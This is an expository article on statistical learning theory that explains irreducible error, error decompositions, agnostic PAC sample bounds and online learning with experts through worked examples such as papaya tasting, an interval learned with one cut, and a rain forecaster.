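# When more learning stops reducing error: irreducible error and systems that keep running

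## What a learner's error is made of

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is a procedure that takes in examples and picks a rule for predicting new cases. Nearly every learner chooses from a limited set of rules, such as straight lines, decision trees of a certain depth or neural networks of a certain size. Its error tends to fall as it receives more examples, but levels off above zero if the set lacks the true rule or the outcome is partly random. Statistical learning theory, a field that began in Russia in the 1960s, explains where that level lies and what could lower it. The level matters most for systems that stay in use, because they keep making mistakes at that rate. With a 2 percent error rate, a system makes about 200 mistakes in ten thousand decisions and about 20,000 in a million.

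### A papaya problem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain the theory with the task of predicting from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that the taster will consider. In the book these are rectangles, such as "tasty if the colour lies in this range and the softness in that one". The *target* is the true relation between the two features and taste. A *loss function* scores each prediction, and the simplest one gives 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A rule's *expected error*, or risk, is its average loss over all the papayas the taster might encounter. The taster cannot compute it, because it depends on a probability distribution that the taster knows only through samples.

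Suppose the papayas are divided equally among four kinds, with these invented chances of being tasty: soft yellow 95 percent, firm yellow 85 percent, soft green 70 percent, and firm green 10 percent.

If colour and softness are the only inputs, the best rule is to predict the likelier outcome for each kind, which means accepting everything except firm green. That rule is still wrong 5, 15, 30 and 10 percent of the time on the four kinds, or 15 percent overall. This 15 percent is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error any rule could reach from these inputs.

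No rectangle covers three of the four kinds and leaves out the fourth. The best rectangle is "yellow ones are tasty", which is wrong 25 percent of the time. This rule is the *best-in-class hypothesis*, and its error rate is the *error floor*. The error floor is ten percentage points above the Bayes error, and that gap is the *approximation error*.

Now the taster eats seven papayas. Two soft yellow and two soft green ones are good, while two firm green ones and, by bad luck, the only firm yellow one are bad. The rule "soft ones are tasty" fits this sample perfectly, but its expected error is 32.5 percent. The extra 7.5 points are *estimation error*, which arises because the taster has to choose a rule using a finite sample. If the taster stops before checking every rectangle and settles for "only soft yellow ones are tasty", the expected error rises to 42.5 percent. The additional ten points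 are *optimisation error*.

In symbols, write $R$ for expected error, $y^*$ for the Bayes rule, $f^*$ for the best-in-class hypothesis, $f_{\text{erm}}$ for the rule that fits the sample best (ERM stands for "empirical risk minimiser") and $\hat f$ for the rule the learner actually ends up with. Then

$$R(\hat f) = \underbrace{R(y^*)}_{\text{Bayes}} + \underbrace{R(f^*) - R(y^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\text{erm}}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_{\text{erm}})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

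or, for the papayas, 42.5 = 15 + 10 + 7.5 + 10. Everything on the right cancels except $R(\hat f)$, so the identity holds for any loss function, as Brown and Ali (2024) note in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*. They credit the split into approximation and estimation to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), added the optimisation term, because finding the exact best fit is often too expensive.

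The optimisation term can be negative, because the rule that best fits the seven papayas is not the best rule for the island. A careless taster who happened to stop at "yellow ones are tasty" would have done better than one who found the best fit. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, instead measures optimisation error on the training sample, where it cannot be negative. This gives an upper bound on the total error rather than an exact equation.

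All four terms refer to one unchanging distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, point out that the standard theory does not include time. If the island's growers switch varieties, every number above changes.

### Which remedy acts on which part

| Part | Papaya example | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | 15 points | new information in the inputs |
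| Approximation error | 10 points | a class with a rule closer to the target |
| Estimation error | 7.5 points | more examples |
| Optimisation error | 10 points | a better search for the best fit |

More tasting would wash out the unlucky firm yellow papaya. The taster would move to "yellow ones are tasty" and stay there, at 25 percent, however many more papayas followed. (How many it takes to get close to the floor is a matter for the next section.)

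More examples reduce estimation error only if the method can make use of them. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give a case where it can't. Suppose 90 percent of cases carry the label +1 whatever the input, so that always answering +1 is wrong 10 percent of the time and no other rule does better. The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar training example. It errs when exactly one of the two labels, the copied one and the true one, is the rare kind, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. This error rate is about the same for a hundred examples as for a billion. The method could have produced the rule "always +1", so the extra eight percentage points are estimation error, and they persist as long as the method uses only one neighbour. Stone proved in 1977 that, for every distribution, this excess shrinks towards zero if the method takes a vote among several neighbours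 and the number of neighbours grows slowly with the sample.

A richer class of rules can reduce the approximation error. If the taster also allows the rule "yellow or soft", the floor drops from 25 to 15 percent. The estimation error usually rises, because the learner has to choose among more rules with the same number of examples. Bottou and Bousquet add computing time to this tradeoff. When time is the limiting resource, optimising less precisely and processing more examples can lower the total error. Of the training algorithms they compared, those that update on one random example at a time were the worst at optimising but generalised best for the computing time used.

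Lowering the Bayes error requires a new clue. Suppose that smell reveals exactly which soft green papayas are good. The Bayes error then falls by 7.5 points, to 7.5 percent. If the taster still uses only rules about colour and softness, the total error stays the same because the approximation error rises by 7.5 points. To reduce the total, the data must include smell and the hypothesis class must include rules that use it.

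Von Luxburg and Schölkopf distinguish two reasons why an outcome can look random, overlapping classes and label noise. Their example of overlap is guessing a person's sex from height: if 60 percent of people who are 1.70 metres tall are male, any guess at that height is wrong at least 40 percent of the time. Label noise means that the recorded answer is itself wrong, as when someone accidentally marks an ordinary email as spam. The two are the same in the mathematics of learning, because both enter through the probability of a label given the input. The distinction still matters in practice, because another measurement can separate overlapping classes but won't correct a wrong label.

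Another gap, not shown in the table, arises because most learners are trained on one loss and judged on another, typically because the loss that matters, such as the share of wrong answers, is hard to optimise directly. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) studies what success on the training loss guarantees about the loss that matters. The classical guarantees assume that the learner can choose any rule, and Zhong argues that they are irrelevant to a learner limited to a particular class of rules. Within such a class, the rule with the lowest training loss may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes. The error floor therefore depends on the loss as well as on the class and the inputs, and a learner can reach the floor for one loss while remaining above the floor for another.

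### Two meanings of "irreducible"

Statistics textbooks usually reserve "irreducible" for noise. They write the outcome as $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is the true dependence on the inputs and $\varepsilon$ is a random term that averages zero. For a given estimate $\hat f$ and given inputs, the expected squared error is $[f(X) - \hat f(X)]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$. The first term is reducible and the second is irreducible. Error from a badly chosen model class counts as reducible, because a better technique could get closer to $f$. The textbooks also allow that $\varepsilon$ may include the effects of variables that nobody measured, so "irreducible" means irreducible with these inputs.

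The wider sense also takes the hypothesis class as given. A problem is *realizable* when the target lies inside the class and *misspecified* when it lies outside. In a misspecified problem, more data cannot remove the error due to the class's limits, just as it cannot remove noise. Papers on such problems often give this error its own name. *Benign Overfitting and Noisy Features* (2020) splits the excess error into bias and variance in the realizable case and adds a third term, similar to approximation error, in the misspecified case. *Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks* (2021) defines "misspecification error" as the sum of two terms. One is the average squared gap between the target and its stand-in within the class, which no sample can change. The other arises because the misfit at the training points affects the fitted coefficients.

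When no rule in the class is perfect, no learner can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David instead require that the learner's error be within a small margin of that of the best rule in the class, a standard known as agnostic learning. A learner can meet this standard and still be wrong a quarter of the time, as the papaya taster would be.

From here on, we state what is held fixed whenever we call an error "irreducible". Bayes error is irreducible given the inputs. The error floor, which is Bayes error plus approximation error, is irreducible given the inputs and the model class. The nearest-neighbour method's 18 percent error is irreducible given the training method, although 10 percent is possible with the same inputs and model class.

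Authors also differ on the meaning of two related terms, "approximation error" and "realizable." *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) compares two definitions of approximation error. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define it as the whole error of the best hypothesis in the class, including noise, which is called the error floor here. Bottou and Bousquet define it as only the excess over the Bayes error, and their definition is used here. In the strict sense, a problem is realizable if some rule in the class makes no mistakes, which excludes noise. The looser sense, used here, requires only that the class contain the target. In this sense, a taster who allows "yellow or soft" faces a realizable problem with an error floor of 15 percent.

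### Bias and variance

Squared error has another well-known split, which Geman and colleagues brought to machine learning in 1992. Over many training samples of the same size, a method's expected error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Noise is the Bayes error. Squared bias is the squared gap between the average prediction and the Bayes prediction, and variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around their average.

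Brown and Ali prove that bias equals approximation error plus part of the estimation error, and that variance equals optimisation error plus the rest of the estimation error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf equate bias with approximation error and variance with estimation error, which holds in ordinary least-squares regression but not in general. Bias can be smaller than approximation error because the part of estimation error it includes can be negative. For instance, the average of two one-step functions is a two-step function, which may lie closer to the target than any one-step function can. In an experiment with regression trees on synthetic data, Brown and Ali found that bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six while approximation error stayed above zero. A bias near zero is therefore poor evidence that the model class contains the target.

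### When extra capacity stops helping

Enlarging a class of rules never raises its error floor, since the old best rule is still available, and lowers the floor exactly when one of the new rules beats the old best. Saying that "past a certain point, a bigger model doesn't help" therefore overstates the main result. Adding "firm yellow or soft green" to the taster's rectangles leaves the floor unchanged, because that rule errs 37.5 percent of the time. Adding "yellow or soft" lowers the floor by ten percentage points, to 15 percent. Enlarging the class further can't help, because no rule about colour and softness has a lower error.

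Neural networks leave a lot of room for such gains. Jiao and colleagues review the universal approximation theorems, which show that even shallow networks, given enough units and a suitable activation function, can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired. Later results add an estimate of the size required. For a function of $d$ inputs with $s$ bounded derivatives, a deep network with $N$ parameters can achieve a worst-case error of about $N^{-s/d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten inputs and one derivative, halving that error takes roughly a thousand times as many parameters ($2^{10}$). With two derivatives, it takes 32 times as many. A learner can therefore look stuck when a much larger network would still reduce its error.

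Irreducible error is only part of the total, and researchers used to expect that estimation error would eventually cancel the gains from a larger model class. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018), Brady Neal and colleagues measured bias and variance in fully connected networks and found that both could fall as width increased on common classification and regression tasks. They also revisited Geman and colleagues' 1992 experiments and concluded that the results had never supported the claim that variance rises with the number of hidden units. A plateau in one network's error is therefore not enough to tell whether the inputs contain no more useful information or the model class is still too small.

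## A rule with one cut-off that must learn an interval

With a single input, we can calculate by hand both a learner's error floor and the number of examples needed to approach it. Let the input be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The true label is 1 if the input is between 0.4 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The learner can only use rules that label inputs above a cut-off $c$ as 1 and the rest as 0, so it only has to choose $c$.

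### The best cut and its error

A cut between 0.4 and 0.9 gives the wrong answer from 0.4 up to $c$, and again from 0.9 to 1. Its error is therefore $(c - 0.4) + 0.1$. The same reasoning for the other positions gives

$$R(c) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - c & \text{if } c \le 0.4 \\ c - 0.3 & \text{if } 0.4 \le c \le 0.9 \\ 1.5 - c & \text{if } c \ge 0.9 \end{cases}$$

The lowest error is 0.1, at $c = 0.4$. All of it comes from the strip above 0.9, and moving the cut can't remove it without adding more error elsewhere, because a rule that outputs 1 at 0.8 must also output 1 at 0.95. The labels contain no noise so far, so the Bayes error is zero and the entire 0.1 is approximation error.

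Now flip each label with probability 5 percent. Where a rule agrees with the interval it is wrong 5 percent of the time, and where it disagrees it is wrong 95 percent of the time. The error becomes $0.05 + 0.9\,R(c)$. The best cut is still 0.4, and it now errs 14 percent of the time: 5 points of Bayes error and 9 points of approximation error. (The approximation error drops from 10 points to 9 because a flipped label in the top strip occasionally makes the wrong answer right.)

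### What a learner can guarantee without knowing the target

The learner sees only labelled examples, not the interval or the flips, so it has to settle for coming close to the best rule in the class. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) named this standard agnostic learning in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, building on a general model by David Haussler. The examples come independently from an arbitrary distribution, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must have an error at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest error in the class. The number of examples it needs may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but must be the same for every distribution. The learner may also answer with a rule from outside the class.

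If the class $H$ contains finitely many rules, it is enough to pick the rule $\hat h$ with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 3*, proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ examples,

$$R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} R(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Suppose the cut can sit at any of 1,001 positions (0, 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1), and let $\delta = 0.05$. About 8,500 examples then guarantee an excess of at most 0.05, which for the noisy interval means an error of at most 19 percent. With about 212,000 examples, the guaranteed excess falls to 0.01 and the error bound to 15 percent. No number of examples will bring the error below 14 percent.

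The proof has three steps:

- Fix one cut. Its error rate on the sample is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones, so Hoeffding's inequality applies: the chance that this rate is more than $t$ away from the true error is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. With 8,500 examples and $t = 0.025$, that is about 1 in 20,000.
- There are 1,001 cuts, so the chance that the sample misleads about any of them is at most 1,001 times as large, or about 5 percent.
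- In the remaining 95 percent of cases, every cut's sample error is within 0.025 of its true error. The chosen cut may look 0.025 better than it is and the best cut 0.025 worse, so the chosen one is at most 0.05 worse than the best.

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. For an excess error of 0.05, going from 1,001 cut positions to a million raises the requirement from 8,500 examples to 14,000.

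### Why the last few points cost so much

Halving the guaranteed excess takes four times as many examples. If the true rule is one of the 1,001 cuts and no label is ever flipped, $\ln(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough, which is about 200 for an excess of 0.05 and 1,000 for 0.01. Halving the excess then takes only twice as many. The guaranteed excess therefore shrinks like $1/n$ when a perfect rule exists and like $1/\sqrt{n}$ when none does. Vaughan (2011), in *Lecture 4*, describes the difference as a penalty of a factor $1/\varepsilon$ for having no perfect target.

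When a perfect rule exists, one mistake is enough to rule out a candidate cut. A cut with a true error of 5 percent has a probability of $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,000, of making no mistakes on 200 examples. When even the best cut makes mistakes, one mistake no longer rules a cut out, so the learner has to compare counts of mistakes, which fluctuate from sample to sample.

A small change to the example makes the better rule much harder to identify. If the flips are removed and the interval ends at 0.71 instead of 0.9, the cut at 0.4 errs 29 percent of the time, and a cut at 1, which never answers 1, errs 31 percent of the time. The two rules give opposite answers on every input above 0.4, and the better one is right in 31 out of 60 of those cases. Choosing between them is like detecting a slightly biased coin. It takes about 4,000 examples to choose correctly 95 percent of the time, and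 the correct choice lowers the error by only two percentage points. If the interval ends at 0.701, the difference in error shrinks to 0.2 points and the number of examples needed rises to about 400,000.

No label in that variant is random, so the slow rate can occur without noise. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this situation, where every input has one fixed label but the labelling rule may lie outside the class. The number of examples needed depends on the *diameter* of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules can disagree. Two cuts on a continuous scale disagree on infinitely many inputs, so the diameter is infinite even if there are only 1,001 cuts. Ben-David and Urner showed in 2014 that for infinite diameters the number of examples must grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$. Ben-David,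 Mansouri and colleagues show that if the diameter is a finite number $K$, a simple class like the cuts requires roughly $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ examples, leaving out logarithmic factors. Recording the inputs to only three decimal places would make $K$ about 1,000 and $K^{1/3}$ about 10.

The trick is to memorise the label of every value the learner has seen and use a fitted rule for the others. The resulting rule is outside the class of cuts, and it relies on each value always having the same label. With 5 percent of labels flipped, some of the stored labels would be wrong.

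### When the best rule is nearly perfect

A class whose best rule errs 0.1 percent of the time ought to behave almost like one with a perfect rule. The theory now describes the transition precisely. It measures the size of a class by its *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, which also covers classes with infinitely many rules. For one cut $d = 1$: a single input can get either label, but of two inputs the lower one can never get a 1 while the higher gets a 0. Write $L^*$ for the error floor. For the hardest distributions, the excess that the best possible learner can guarantee is of the order

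$$\sqrt{\frac{L^* d}{n}} + \frac{d}{n}$$

The square root contains $L^*$ because the number of mistakes made by a rule that rarely errs varies little from sample to sample. The two terms are equal at $n = d/L^*$, which is about 1,000 examples for one cut and a floor of 0.1 percent, ignoring constants. The guarantee improves at the fast rate before that point and at the slow rate afterwards, so a low floor delays the slowdown but doesn't prevent it.

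The lower bound behind this formula is from the 1990s, but until this year nobody had a learner that matched it everywhere. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, proved that any method that must answer with a rule from the class, including picking the rule with the fewest training mistakes, falls short of the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/L^*)}$, about 2.6 for a floor of 0.1 percent. Their method looks for pairs of near-best rules that disagree on many inputs. On inputs where all the pairs agree, the problem is easier than the original, and an ordinary best fit does well. On the rare inputs where some pair disagrees, the method fits a separate rule.

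This left very small floors open. *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) covered floors of about $d/n$ with majority votes among rules fitted to different parts of the sample, but its bound has 2.1 times the floor instead of the floor itself. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) removed that factor and matched the lower bound at every floor, up to a constant. The constant in the theorem is 200 million, so the result gives the shape of the curve but no usable number of examples. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) shows that a very simple method is optimal at a floor of zero, which is to split the sample into three parts, fit a mistake-free rule to each and take a majority vote.

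The plain best fit had long counted as optimal for agnostic learning, even though it is not optimal in the easier case where a perfect rule exists. Asilis and colleagues explain that the agnostic standard judges a learner by its worst distribution. The worst distributions have high error floors, so a learner could waste examples on easier distributions and still count as optimal.

### The interval is easier than the guarantee

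All of these guarantees must hold even for the least favourable distribution, and the noisy interval is a more favourable case. A cut at 0.41 looks at least as good as the cut at 0.40 only if at least half of the examples between them have flipped labels. With 500 examples, about five fall there, and each has a 95 percent chance of carrying the right label. Adding up the chances of such an error for all cuts on both sides shows that about 500 examples are enough to land within 0.01 of the best cut with 95 percent probability. The general bound requires 212,000, and with that many examples the learner would almost certainly find the cut at exactly 0.4.

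A newer branch of the theory describes how the excess shrinks when the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, prove that the best achievable rate for any class with at least two rules is one of four:

- *Exponential*, $e^{-n}$, for finite classes. Among the 1,001 cuts, the runner-up is 0.09 points worse than the best. Once the sample is large enough to resolve that gap, the chance of choosing wrongly collapses.
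- *Just short of exponential* for some infinite classes, such as cuts on the whole numbers.
- *Faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$*, with no better rate that holds for every distribution. Cuts on a continuous scale belong here.
- *Arbitrarily slow*, for the richest classes.

On a continuous scale, someone trying to locate a cut can keep asking "is the cut above this point?" forever, because each question can always halve the remaining range and every sequence of answers fits some cut. This is not possible on the whole numbers, where the first "no" leaves only finitely many cuts.

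These are the rates of the best possible learners. Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, found that picking the rule with the fewest training mistakes converges exponentially fast for finite classes and faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ for infinite classes of finite VC dimension. It can converge arbitrarily slowly for classes of infinite VC dimension.

However, each of these rates contains constants that depend on the distribution. When the interval ends at 0.701, the exponential phase begins only after hundreds of thousands of examples. A learner that doesn't know the interval can use the worst-case bound, but not the faster rate, to decide when to stop collecting data.

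### More cut positions, or a second cut

The table shows whether extra capacity helps. For each of five classes of rules, it lists the floor for the noisy interval and the number of examples that guarantees an excess of at most 0.05 (with $\delta = 0.05$ as before).

| Rules allowed | Number of rules | Error floor | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one cut, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 | 5 | 23% | 4,200 |
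| one cut, 1,001 positions | 1,001 | 14% | 8,500 |
| the same, plus "1 below $c$" | 2,002 | 14% | 9,000 |
| one cut, 1,000,001 positions | 1,000,001 | 14% | 14,000 |
| two cuts, "1 between $a$ and $b$" | 500,500 | 5% | 13,500 |

With only five positions, the best cut is 0.5. A finer grid that includes 0.4 lowers the error, but adding more positions after that doesn't lower it further. Allowing rules that answer 1 below the cut doesn't help either, since the best of those is wrong 41 percent of the time. A second cut removes the approximation error because the class then includes the rule "1 between 0.4 and 0.9". The remaining error comes from the 5 percent of labels that are flipped, and a third cut would not reduce it.

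The class with a million positions is about twice as large as the class with two cuts, needs slightly more examples and has a floor nearly three times as high. The number of rules determines how much data the learner needs but is a poor predictor of the floor.

With very few examples, the smaller class can still have the better guarantee. The bound for the two-cut class drops below the bound for the 1,001 single cuts at about 180 examples. At that point both bounds allow an error of nearly 49 percent, so the comparison matters little in practice.

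A larger class can also be harder to search, but the search remains practical for cuts on a line. Kearns and colleagues give a method that finds the best-fitting function with any given number of steps. It sorts the examples and, for each possible start of the last step, combines that step with the best fit found for everything to its left. The number of operations grows only polynomially with the number of examples and steps.

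In some other simple classes, a nearly best rule is much harder to find. One such class contains rules that answer 1 when every condition on a list holds, such as "has a fever and has no rash". Kearns and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly best rule of this kind, even if it knows the exact formula that generates the labels, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The learner's problem is then optimisation error, which more data will not remove.

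### Classes that grow with the data

The second cut worked because somebody knew that the target was an interval. A learner without that knowledge can enlarge its class of rules as examples arrive. Suppose it divides the range from 0 to 1 into $k$ equal bins and answers with the majority label in each. With eight bins, the ends of the interval fall inside two of them, and the best rule is wrong from 0.375 to 0.4 and from 0.875 to 0.9. The eight-bin class therefore has an error floor of 9.5 percent, already below that of any single cut. The approximation error is less than $1/k$, so it vanishes as the bins shrink. Each bin must also hold enough examples for correct labels to outnumber flipped ones, so $k$ must grow more slowly than the number of examples $n$, as $k = \sqrt{n}$ does.

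Von Luxburg and Schölkopf distinguish two properties that textbooks both call "consistency". A learner is *consistent with respect to a class* if its error approaches that of the best rule in the class, and *Bayes-consistent* if its error approaches the Bayes error. The one-cut learner has only the first, weaker property, and its error approaches 14 percent. The learner with shrinking bins is Bayes-consistent, so its error approaches 5 percent. This second learner is also *universally* consistent, because its error approaches the Bayes error for every distribution on the range, as does that of Stone's nearest-neighbour vote.

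The class must grow slowly. A learner that allows every possible function from the start can pick one that repeats the label of each example it has seen and answers 0 everywhere else. This function makes no mistakes on the sample but errs half the time on new inputs, however large the sample.

Universal consistency does not fully solve the problem of approximation error, because it does not bound how many samples a learner needs to reach a low error. Krishnamurthy proves that no such bound can hold for every target. For any learner and any sample size $n$, if there are at least $2n$ possible inputs, the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some noise-free target.

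The argument uses $2n$ equally likely inputs and considers every way of labelling them. The learner sees at most half of the inputs. For any input it hasn't seen, the labellings form pairs that differ only at that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer for both and is wrong for exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong half the time on unseen inputs and at least a quarter of the time overall. The error rate for at least one labelling must be at least as high as this average.

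So some sample size is enough for any given target, but the size needed has no upper limit across targets. Suppose that the label alternates between 0 and 1 in a thousand stripes of equal width, again with 5 percent flips, and that the learner uses $\sqrt{n}$ bins. With 10,000 examples it has 100 bins, each holding five stripes of either label, and its error is 50 percent. The error is still 50 percent with 62,500 examples (250 bins) and with 250,000 examples (500 bins). With a million examples each bin covers exactly one stripe, and the error falls to about 5 percent. Someone who plotted the error at the three smaller sample sizes would see a flat line and might well conclude that the remaining error was irreducible. Anyone who fits a curve to measured errors to estimate their limit, as researchers do for language models, assumes that there will be no such late drop.

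The stripes could be narrower still. In the argument about unseen inputs, the bad target may change with the sample size. Hanneke and Moran give a stronger result for the richest classes. For any rate of shrinking to zero, however slow, every learner has a fixed distribution on which its excess error exceeds that rate again and again as the sample grows.

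## A forecaster that must predict every day

The learner with one cut collected its examples before it was tested. Many systems have no such practice period. In *online learning*, the learner predicts, finds out the right answer and predicts again, and every mistake counts from the start.

A forecaster must predict each morning whether it will rain. It first sees the predictions of 1,024 advisers, each either "rain" or "dry", and by evening everyone knows which predictions were right. The advisers can be people, weather models or fixed rules that turn a barometer reading into a forecast. The score is the number of days on which the forecaster is wrong, for as long as it runs. A wrong forecast adds one to the score and has no effect on later days. Later sections cover errors that affect later steps, changing environments and mistakes that nobody can repair.

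### One adviser who is never wrong

Suppose that one adviser is always right, but the forecaster doesn't know which. The *halving algorithm* keeps a list of the advisers who have made no mistakes so far and predicts what the majority of them predict. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, gives a short proof that this forecaster makes at most $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ mistakes, ever:

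- The list starts with 1,024 names.
- When the forecaster is wrong, at least half of the advisers on the list were wrong too, so at least half of the names come off.
- After ten mistakes, at most $1{,}024/2^{10} = 1$ name is left. The perfect adviser never comes off the list, so that name is the perfect adviser's, and an eleventh mistake is impossible.

If several advisers are perfect, the limit on mistakes is lower. With 64 perfect advisers, the list can't shrink below 64 names, so the forecaster can make at most four mistakes.

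The proof assumes nothing about the weather, so it holds even if an opponent chooses the order of the days. For the same reason, the result does not limit when the mistakes come. If all the listed advisers agree for thirty years, the forecaster makes no mistakes in that time, but the list stays the same. The forecaster could still make ten mistakes, starting the next day.

Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, distinguish the total number of mistakes from the chance of a mistake on the next trial, and show how extra assumptions connect the two. Suppose that each of the 1,024 advisers is equally likely to be the perfect one, that each day's conditions come independently from one distribution, and that the forecaster copies a randomly chosen adviser from the list. The chance of a mistake on a given day is then at most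 the expected information from that day's answer about which adviser is perfect. All the answers together can give at most $\ln 1{,}024 \approx 6.9$ units of information, and the expected daily amount never increases, so on day 1,000 it is at most 6.9/1,000. The chance of a mistake that day is therefore below 0.7 percent.

### Littlestone dimension

A large number of advisers can make the problem look much harder than it is. Suppose each of the 1,024 advisers predicts rain on exactly one date, and no two pick the same date. The majority says "dry" every day until only two advisers are left, and the first rainy day identifies the perfect adviser. The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake here, although the general limit for 1,024 advisers is still ten mistakes.

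Littlestone found the exact number of mistakes an opponent can force for any class of rules, now called the *Littlestone dimension*. In the game behind it, the opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. At least one rule in the class must always fit every label declared so far. The opponent's plan is a tree in which each branching point holds an input and its two branches stand for the two labels. For every path from top to bottom, at least one rule in the class must fit all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree of this kind.

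An opponent with a tree of depth $d$ can force any deterministic learner into $d$ mistakes by always following the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction. Littlestone's "standard optimal algorithm" never makes more than $d$ mistakes if the class contains a perfect rule. For each possible label, it computes the Littlestone dimension of the rules that would survive if that label were correct, and it predicts the label with the larger dimension. Every mistake lowers the dimension of the surviving rules by at least one. Otherwise both groups of rules would have trees of depth $d$, and joining those trees under the current input would make a tree of depth $d+1$, which contradicts the definition of $d$.

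The Littlestone dimension of the previous section's 1,001 cuts is 9, because each question can halve the remaining range. On a continuous scale the halving never ends, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1. Such cuts are easy to learn from random examples, but an opponent who chooses the inputs can cause mistakes forever, even though a perfect cut exists. Randomising helps the learner little, because if the opponent picks each label by a coin flip and keeps narrowing the range, the learner is still wrong on half the days on average.

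### When every adviser is sometimes wrong

The halving algorithm fails if no adviser is perfect, because it removes an adviser after a single mistake and so eventually removes them all, including the best. No algorithm can guarantee a finite number of mistakes in this case, since the weather might be as unpredictable as a coin flip. The usual standard is therefore *regret*, the forecaster's mistakes minus those of the best single adviser over the same days.

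A forecaster cannot guarantee even small regret if the weather can respond to the forecast, as Thomas Cover pointed out in 1965. Suppose one adviser always says "rain", another always says "dry", and the weather is always the opposite of the forecast. The forecaster is wrong every day, while one of the two advisers is right on at least half the days. To remove this problem, the day's weather must not depend on the day's forecast, and the forecaster must choose partly at random.

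Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, replace the list with weights, so that a mistake reduces an adviser's influence without ending it. The randomised version below follows Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009), in *Agnostic Online Learning*:

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Each morning, add up the weights of the advisers who say "rain" and divide by the total weight.
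3. Predict rain with that probability. (Picking one adviser at random, in proportion to weight, and copying the forecast has the same effect.)
4. Each evening, multiply the weight of every adviser who was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$, where the *learning rate* $\eta$ is a small positive number. Leave the other weights alone.

A deterministic version always follows the side with more weight, but its guaranteed limit on mistakes is about twice the number the best adviser makes. When 51 percent of the weight is on the wrong side, the deterministic forecaster is certain to be wrong, while the randomised one is wrong with probability 0.51.

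To bound the randomised forecaster's mistakes, let $p$ be the share of weight held by the advisers who are wrong on a given day. This is also the forecaster's chance of being wrong. The evening update multiplies the total weight by $1 - p(1 - e^{-\eta})$, which is at most $e^{-\eta p + \eta^2/8}$ by a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma. With $N$ advisers and a horizon of $T$ days, the total weight at the end is therefore at most $N e^{-\eta E + \eta^2 T/8}$, where $E$ is the expected number of mistakes. It is also at least $e^{-\eta M^*}$, the final weight of the best adviser, who made $M^*$ mistakes. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

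$$E \le M^* + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The second term is large if the learning rate is too low, because good advisers then take a long time to stand out. The third is large if the rate is too high, because the forecaster then overreacts to single mistakes. Choosing $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes

$$E \le M^* + \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

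Suppose the best adviser is wrong on 1 percent of days. Over 100,000 days, the right learning rate cuts an adviser's weight by 2.3 percent per mistake. The best adviser makes 1,000 mistakes and the bound's two extra terms are 294 each, so the forecaster's expected number of mistakes is at most about 1,589. Over 10 million days, the bound is about 105,900. The error rate allowed by the bound falls from 1.59 to 1.06 percent and approaches 1 percent over longer horizons, but the number of mistakes it allows rises by more than 104,000.

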